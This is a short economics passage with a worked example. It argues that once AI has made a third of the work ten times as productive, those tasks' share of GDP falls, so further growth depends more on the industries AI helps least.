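Industry detail matters more for growth as AI's gains get larger. Suppose that in the economy where AI helps with a third of the work, it has already made that work ten times as productive. At an elasticity of 0.5, with workers free to move, those tasks' share of GDP has fallen from 33% to 14%. Making them another 10% more productive would add 1.3% to GDP, while a 10% improvement in everything else would add 8.5%. A government planning for long-run growth would then learn more from a list of the industries AI helps least than from a list of those it helps most.
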